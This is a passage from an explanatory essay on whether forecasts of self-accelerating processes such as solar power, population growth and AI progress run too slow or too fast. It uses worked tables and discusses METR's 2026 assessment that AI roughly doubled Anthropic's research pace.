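The gap is the effective compute needed divided by the amount available now, and s, h and a are the doublings per year from spending, hardware and algorithms. The next table uses illustrative round numbers, not Cotra's own. In it, the gap is a factor of about a trillion, or 40 doublings, spending doubles every 24 months, and compute per dollar doubles every 30 months.

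| Algorithms double in efficiency every | Total doublings a year | Wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.3 | 31 years | 2051 |
| 15 months | 1.7 | 24 years | 2044 |
| 10 months | 2.1 | 19 years | 2039 |

An error in one growth rate can move the predicted date by 12 years. Setting the target a thousand times too high adds only ten doublings, or about eight years in the first row. Biological comparisons are extremely rough, but errors in the growth rates can matter just as much.

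Alexander argues on the blog Astral Codex Ten that the rate Cotra got wrong was the one for algorithmic progress. Cotra had only one study of it, by Hernandez and Brown, and rounded down an estimate that was already far too low. Alexander thinks that rounding up would still have made the predicted date much too late.

A reader of the blog instead suspected social pressure: if the algorithm figure had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted something else to keep the conclusion respectable. The reader pointed out that Cotra later made about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply a higher rate for algorithms. Those changes show that Cotra had other choices, but not why Cotra made the original ones. The missing-data explanation is easier to check and doesn't require guessing at motives.

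Exponential growth bias doesn't explain either case, since the model calculated compound growth correctly. We can't yet check the predicted date itself, because AI has not transformed the world economy.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%.

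The errors varied a lot. In the scenario, AI systems' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company. Its revenue reached about $20 billion a year, more than the predicted $18 billion. For time horizons, the ratio was 1.04 against the path implied by the forecasters' model and 0.66 against the path they published. The two paths differed because the published graph contained an error.

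The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse measure.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and late 2028. That delay is small compared with the error in researchers' forecasts about mathematics, which were off by decades. The lag may also be temporary, since Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario.

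Some overshooting was to be expected, because Kokotajlo and colleagues set the scenario in the year they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Waiting times have a long tail, so the most likely date comes before the median. In the example of the 100 milestones, the median wait is 10 years and the most likely wait is 6.2. A calibrated forecaster who published the most likely date would give too early a date 76% of the time, with a typical pace ratio of 0.62. The real forecasters' uncertainty may have been different, but a ratio of 0.65 or 0.75 is not clear evidence that their beliefs were biased.

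Company leaders also tended to predict events too early. Todd finds that things they expected in six months usually took six to 18, a pace ratio of 0.33 to 1. This is a rule of thumb, not a count of all their statements. Their more important predictions have not come due. By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each predicted artificial general intelligence within five years, or by about 2030.

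Some older predictions about jobs and products failed more clearly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Two of Elon Musk's predictions about Tesla also missed their dates. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year.

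### Ability and use

Hinton's prediction combined the date when AI would gain an ability with the date when that ability would be used. An AI system can be better than a radiologist at finding tumours on one kind of scan without replacing the radiologist, who also carries out procedures, advises other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis. The use of driverless cars has also lagged behind their ability. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but then had to expand city by city.

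The surveys of researchers mostly concern what AI will be able to do. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, make AI do it in less than a year. Participants were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Even by that standard, researchers gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, when the combined forecast for truck driving was 2027. AI researcher was the only one of the four occupations for which they gave an earlier date.

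But economic use sometimes outpaces forecasts. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about as much as they underestimated many benchmark scores. Revenue can grow quickly when millions of people use AI for part of their work, while automating an occupation requires AI to do nearly all of the work involved.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Among staff at Anthropic, where the research was done, 91% expected the discovery and over half expected AI to be able to do that much of their job.

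## Whether the well-known cases are a fair sample

Forecasts for solar power, COVID-19 and AI's progress in mathematics were too slow, and these cases are well known partly because the growth was so large. People tend to call a process self-accelerating after it has accelerated, so a list of examples will consist mostly of processes that took off. Forecasts that are unbiased across all processes will still seem too slow, on average, for the ones on such a list.

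In May 2026, for example, news broke of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. That chance had dropped to 5% by the time Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* appeared. An outbreak like this could in principle grow the way COVID-19 did, but if it fades, people won't think of it when they list self-accelerating processes.

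### One hundred candidates

Suppose that each of 100 processes has a 20% chance of growing 100-fold over the next ten years, and will otherwise double. Forecasters know these odds and forecast the median outcome, a doubling, for every process. Eighty processes double, and the other twenty end up 50 times higher than forecast. A historian who studies only those twenty will conclude that expert forecasts are always much too slow, although every forecast was a correct median.

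The forecasters could have given the mean instead, which is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6. The table compares these two forecasts with a third, the geometric mean.

| Forecast for every process | The 80 that double | The 20 that take off | Average log error, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | exact | 50 times too low | +0.78 |
| 4.4 (geometric mean) | 2.2 times too high | 23 times too low | 0 |
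| 21.6 (mean) | 10.8 times too high | 4.6 times too low | −1.60 |

Forecasts equal to the mean would have been much too high for 80 of the 100 processes. The historian would still call them too slow, because any forecast below 100 is too low for the 20 that took off.

The last column shows a problem with judging forecasters by their average log error. When the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, a correct median has an average log error of zero. Here the possible outcomes are so lopsided that a forecaster who gave the correct median would average +0.78 over all 100 processes and be judged too slow. It is better to ask forecasters for probabilities. If they say that each process has a 20% chance of growing 100-fold, we can check whether about 20 of the 100 did.

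However, probabilities don't help if the historian has already discarded the other eighty processes. The historian picked the twenty famous cases because they had taken off, so their success doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong to give each one a 20% chance. Ignoring that selection would seem to prove the forecasters wrong, because the chance that all twenty would take off was about 1 in 100 trillion if the processes are independent.

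### Which evidence is affected

This objection does not apply to the psychology experiments on exponential growth bias, because the researchers chose the series before the participants answered. It is also fairly weak against forecasting contests. Steinhardt's contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament both set their questions in advance, and each produced some forecasts that were too fast and some that were too slow.

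The early COVID-19 surveys are a mixed case. The modellers made each weekly forecast before anyone knew the outcome, but a disease that had died out in January 2020 would probably not have prompted a survey.

The objection is more serious for solar power. People are interested in old solar projections largely because solar succeeded, even though Way and colleagues did not simply pick the worst ones. AI researchers' forecast about the great open problems of mathematics also attracts attention because AI solved one so soon. The forecasts in both cases were far too slow, but we can't use them to estimate how often experts make errors of that size.

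### The doomsday curve

People also remember absurdly high forecasts. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a doomsday curve in which the human population reaches infinity in November 2026.

The usual models assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can work together against hunger and disease, so a larger population might grow faster. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

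growth rate = a·N^(1/k)

Their historical estimates put k at 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population. The population then depends only on the number of years, τ, left before the critical date:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

The formula gives 1.9 billion people with 100 years left, 3.7 billion with 50 years left, and 18 billion with ten years left. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7%.

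Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the critical date with the same equation. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The researchers put their own error at about ten years. Most of this improvement comes from being closer to the date. As a share of the time remaining, the error falls only from about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about a seventh for Napoleon and the 1960 paper. These margins assume that the growth law will continue to hold. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

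The next table compares the date the 1960 curve gives for each population with the year the world actually reached it. The pace ratio is measured from 1960.

| World population | Year on the curve | Year reached | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 | 1.4 |
| 5 billion | 1989 | 1987 | 1.1 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 | 0.9 |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 | 0.8 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 | 0.7 |

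For about thirty years, world population grew faster than even the doomsday forecast predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

Part of this lead existed from the start, because the curve gave 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. The population then grew faster than the curve for a while. In the late 1960s it grew by 2.1% a year, compared with about 1.7% for the curve. Its growth rate then fell, while the curve's kept rising and reached 3.7% in 2000. At the start of 2026 the curve stood at about 205 billion people, roughly 25 times the actual population.

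*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's error to its lack of a limit on resources. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues instead that more people had meant more new technology, which had in turn supported more people. When population growth slowed in the 1960s, technology kept improving but no longer produced a matching increase in people. This explanation fits the facts better, because scarce resources would have slowed growth mainly by raising death rates, but the birth rate fell instead. Von Foerster and colleagues had also predicted that food production would keep pace for at least three more generations, and the world now supports over five billion more people than in 1960.

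In 1960, human population would have been an obvious choice for a list of self-accelerating processes, since two thousand years of data supported it, but it would be a strange choice today because its growth has slowed. Nuclear power has a similar history. If we drop such processes from the list once they slow down, we also drop the forecasts that were too fast.

### Scoring every forecast in a set

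One way to avoid this problem is to score a whole set of forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright assessed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true in time. Those about computers and communications did much better than the rest.

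This suggests that Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic, but such a list is biased in the opposite direction from a list of famous surprises. A prediction that something will exist by 2000 counts as correct whether it arrives in 1970 or 1999, so the list can show that forecasts were too fast but not that they were too slow. It also leaves out every innovation that Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee.

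Forecasts that name a date are more informative because they can be too early or too late. In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues reviewed technology forecasts from many sources and found that forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall. The predictions were more accurate for information technology than for technologies with physical effects, such as weapons, in their assessment.

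These reviews are evidence against the idea that expert forecasts of technology in general are too slow. They are weaker evidence about self-accelerating processes, because they grouped forecasts by field or method rather than by whether the technology had a feedback loop.

Old forecasts are also often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. "Reliable" could mean usually right about tomorrow or accurate a week ahead. A reviewer who knows the history can easily, without meaning to, choose the reading that makes the forecaster look right or wrong. Leaving out every vague forecast avoids this problem but may remove most of the set.

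### A million market forecasts

Prediction markets largely avoid vagueness because traders need to know what will count as a yes. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 70 cents, the price implies a probability of about 70%.

The largest study of such forecasts so far appeared in October 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subject areas, and were made a few hours to several years ahead.

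Overall, the forecasts were very well calibrated. Events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration was good early on, while information was still scarce. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that it was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. The forecasts became more accurate later mainly because traders got better at telling which events would happen.

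Calibration was worse on some subjects. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events involving elections.

Market probabilities for technology questions were too high, which is the opposite of what we would expect if forecasters were always too slow about technology. When a question is about whether something new will happen by a deadline, a probability that is too high means that people expected it too soon. But this doesn't show that forecasts of self-accelerating technologies were too fast, because the technology category mixes many kinds of question.

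| Type of question | Number | Expected yes | Actual yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a company release a product by a certain date? | 900 | 270 | 225 |
| Will a fast-growing quantity pass a certain level? | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| All technology questions | 1,000 | 300 | 275 |

In this made-up example, the platform overestimates technology events as a whole but badly underestimates the fast-growing quantities. The error doesn't show up in the overall result because there are nine times as many questions about products as about fast-growing quantities.

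The markets' good overall record also doesn't show that individual experts are well calibrated. A market price combines many people's judgements, and traders can correct it every day as news arrives, whereas an expert's published projection for 2035 is one person's judgement and isn't updated daily.

Forecasting platforms choose their questions in advance, so the questions include scares that come to nothing, which a list of famous surprises leaves out. But the questions still aren't a random sample of possible events. People tend to write them about whatever is in the news, so a question about an outbreak is more likely to appear after the outbreak has reached a cruise ship than while it is spreading unnoticed.

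### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a list of processes, fixed before anyone knows which will take off. Each process would need a feedback loop that researchers could already identify, such as falling costs that attract more buyers. Fast growth alone would not be enough, because it can have other causes. Processes that stalled would stay on the list, and any milestone not reached by its predicted date would count as late.

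Forecasters would start from the same up-to-date figures and give probabilities for a range of levels on a fixed date. They would also forecast processes without feedback over the same period. If their forecasts were equally slow for both kinds of process, something other than feedback would probably be causing the error.

The test would also need many unrelated processes. Suppose we count the processes that finish above the forecasters' median. If the medians are correct, each has a 50% chance of doing so.

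| Unrelated processes | Number above the median needed as evidence of slowness | Chance of reaching it if forecasts are correct | Chance if 70% of processes tend to beat the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 2.2% | 51% |
| 50 | 33 | 1.6% | 78% |

With 25 processes, the test would miss even this fairly strong slowness about half the time. Fifty would be much better, but it would be hard to find that many independent ones. The growth of solar power is linked to that of batteries because each makes the other more useful, and one new AI model can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks at once.

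## Whether forecasters foresaw AI speeding up AI research

AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. If better AI speeds up this work, each improvement helps the next one come sooner.

Forecasts of this speed-up have been both too high and too low. In early 2025 a group of programmers expected AI tools to cut their working time by about a quarter, but the tools made them slower. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Even the most aggressive model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an effect that large.

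### A model of the research loop

Economists describe the loop with two quantities. A is the efficiency of AI software, so when A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. R is research effort, which combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and the computing power for experiments. Apart from a constant,

growth rate of A = A^(−β)·R^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. If effort stays constant, growth slows down. But if AI does the research, effort may rise in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). This is the equation dx/dt = r·x^p again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

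If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes 7% less time than the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before. Growth can accelerate gradually even when the ratio is above 1. With a ratio of 1.2, A has to improve a thousandfold in this example before its growth rate doubles.

The ratio λ/β can be estimated from past growth. When A grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that A and R have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1. They also list other estimates of software progress. The last column of the table shows the ratio each would imply if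 research effort tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| First stage of training | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These figures are consistent with the loop either speeding up or fading. The estimates for all stages favour a speed-up, but effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the ratio. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

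Effort may also fail to rise in step with A, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) must add to research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They put the threshold at 15%, assuming that λ/β is 1. Engineers' own reports suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, although the figure has been rising. At the highest λ/β in the table, the threshold would be only 7%, which the reported gain already exceeds.

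In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call these parameter estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even below the threshold, AI can speed up progress, but other inputs must also contribute for the pace to keep rising.

### Does scarce computing power break the loop?

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If AI multiplies the work researchers can do but the company has no additional chips for experiments, progress may speed up by much less. The table shows two views of how much less.

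| Research labour | Software progress if labour can partly replace experiments | Software progress if experiments always take half the original time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.0 times |

The middle column uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this formula to Anthropic. The right-hand column cannot exceed 2, because even infinitely fast researchers would have to wait for their experiments. While AI only doubles research labour, the two views predict almost the same progress. It is therefore hard to tell from early data which is right, just as it is hard to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling from its early part.

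Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how readily companies replace one input with the other when relative prices change. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models also need larger experiments.

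AI systems that do research also need computing power. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

The loop could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the software. If two steps of training each cost $50 and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 to $55. Further progress on that step cannot bring the total below $50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

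Chips may become less scarce, however, because revenue from better AI pays for more of them, and their total supply is growing about 3.3-fold a year. This hardware loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take time to build.

### What a changing pace does to dates

Imagine a milestone that needs W months of work at today's pace. If the pace doubles every D months, the work takes

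t = D × log₂(1 + W × ln 2 / D)

months. For W = 48 and D = 12, that is 23 months. If the pace stops rising once it reaches twice today's, the first year completes about 17 months' worth of work and the other 31 take just over 15 months, for a total of 27.

| What happens to the pace | 48 months of work takes | 120 months of work takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is today | 48 months | 120 months |
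| Doubles in 12 months, then drops back | 43 | 115 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 30 | 52 |
| Doubles in 12 months, then stays there | 27 | 63 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 23 | 36 |

Whether the pace stalls at twice today's changes the date of the nearer milestone by only four months, but that of the more distant one by more than two years. The dispute about computing power therefore matters much more for distant milestones, provided the pace is doubling.

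### The speed-up that programmers expected in 2025

The best early test of AI's effect on programmers contradicted the forecasts. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and outside experts also predicted a speed-up, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Afterwards, the developers still estimated that AI had reduced their working time by 20%.

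Tasks with AI therefore took about 57% longer than the developers had forecast. Their forecast was too fast, though the study tested only 16 developers, who knew their projects very well. The 95% interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%.

METR, which had run the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced working time by 18% among ten of the original developers and by 4% among 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero.

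METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If such tasks make up a fifth of a developer's working hours and AI saves 4% on the rest, leaving them out lowers the measured saving from 21% to 4%.

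Surveys include the enthusiasts but rely on self-reports, which were wrong in the first trial. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work. They reported a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. The first figure is for a period when the trial measured a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

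The respondents also forecast a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. By their own estimates, the figure had risen by 0.7 in the past year, but they expected it to rise by only 0.5 in the next. This is trend damping, since even linear growth would have given 2.7. They may have overestimated how much AI was already helping them and underestimated how quickly its contribution would grow.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

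Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. They saw internal benchmark results, unpublished forecasts, and data on computing and staff numbers, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

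Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further acceleration in the coming year.

To double overall AI progress, researchers must work far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that half of normal progress comes from better software and half from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally for software and only labour increases, labour must rise ninefold (3²). Ideas also get harder to find as researchers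 use them up more quickly. Cotra's estimate is roughly tenfold, with much uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but METR's first trial is a reason not to rely on that agreement.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, since progress doubled without faster growth in compute. If experiments took up half of the original research time and could not be sped up, for example, software progress could never have tripled. But if they took up a quarter, a tenfold rise in labour would speed up software progress 3.1 times, and unlimited labour would speed it up only four times. A bottleneck of that size would fit METR's result and still stop the acceleration soon. Davidson therefore expects automated AI research much sooner than before, but has become only moderately more confident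 that progress will then keep accelerating.

### What forecasters had expected

Several well-informed people had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The AI Futures Project turned METR's judgement into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Multiplying the extra 0.9 by 80% gives 0.72, which also implies a speed-up of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the forecasters had published probabilities from their model of AI progress. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%.

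Anthropic, which had access to its own data, came closer. In its August report, it said publicly that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

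This forecast was partly about the present, which outsiders could not see. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February case on these risks for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Forecasters who consider only when full automation will arrive may miss this earlier acceleration.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast. Lifland and colleagues now all think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. In August, the group's earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive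 before 2028.

They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in labour at a constant percentage rate | mid-2028 |
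| Keep only the runs of their full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The dates are far from independent, though they look consistent. Most of them rely on what Anthropic and its staff have reported, so an error in those reports would shift several dates together. The February date is also less reliable because Lifland and colleagues forecast from only the few runs in which their old model matches METR's result. The model gave that result less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong about more than the present speed-up, and the forecasters could not establish why it had failed. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave later dates.

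How far the old forecast should move depends on how precise the new measurement is. Suppose a forecaster's median for AI's effect was 1.25-fold, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. If METR's figure of 1.7 has a standard error of about a third, the best combined estimate is only about 1.36. The AI Futures Project moved much further because it no longer trusts the old forecast. That larger change is reasonable if the project's model left something out, but less so if METR's estimate is too high.

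### How solid the doubling is

METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that most informed METR's conclusions, to keep information from competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted material, much of which it says had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, and its staff saw data that no other outsider has seen. Still, readers have to trust its judgement that AI deserves 80% of the credit, because the reasons for that figure were redacted.

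The public figures are less clear than the headline. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores would understate the real acceleration.

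Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. Such a jump would bring all later milestones forward by the same amount, whereas a lasting rise in pace would bring more distant milestones forward by more. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

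Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling both labour and experimental computing triples software progress, but tripling labour alone raises it only 1.8-fold. After allowing for extra computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about *training* compute does not rule this out, because the extra computing may have gone into experiments. However, Tadepalli infers the increase in experimental computing from Anthropic's incentives, not from its accounts.

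These doubts decide whether the earlier forecasts were wrong. The table gives the speed-up due to AI for different readings of the evidence.

| Overall acceleration | AI's part, if it caused 80% | AI's part, if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of what METR finds unsurprising) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 (high end) | 2.60 | 2.00 |

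Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 was about right in the top two rows and clearly too low in the other two. Forecasters probably underestimated the speedup, because METR's conclusion also rests on evidence beyond these scores. But the size of their error is much less certain than the 4% figure suggests, and it concerns one company in one year.

### Benchmarks and real work

In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI says it has reached a goal it announced the previous autumn, to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, this forecast was on time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive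 self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for each day its human researchers work. But OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than such figures suggest.

In November a second OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), showed that the agents' performance varies widely by task. According to Udinmwen, they complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for running models efficiently.

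Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with time horizons estimated from ECI scores. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models of 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The gap also widened between June and October. If Naam is right, forecasts that extend benchmark trends are much too fast, even when they predict the benchmarks correctly.

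One of the three objections Naam discusses is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. The 26.7 hours are converted from another scale, so the conversion could account for part of the gap. Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not published enough, so METR and Naam could both be right about the companies they studied.

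The objection about impossible tasks may matter most. Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can solve, but researchers don't know in advance which of their requests are impossible. If 15% of them are, an AI must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no AI can reach 80%, however short the tasks are. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Agents that succeed at almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks must have a 50% horizon far longer than 12 minutes, so many of their failures on short tasks probably have little to do with length. But agents that lack information about the project would produce the same pattern, and that would be a real weakness in the agents.

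Agents with a short time horizon can also provide a useful speed-up. A researcher might give an agent tasks that take three hours by hand, spend 20 minutes checking each result, and do the task by hand when the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the average task takes just under two hours, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if checking took no time, the speed-up on these tasks would be less than twofold. Reaching the tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers for Anthropic would require much higher success rates, or valuable work that nobody would otherwise have done.

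Another measure comes closer to that range. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to OpenAI's programming tool Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated these times, and the best days are a poor guide to typical ones.

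### Can AI do the inventing?

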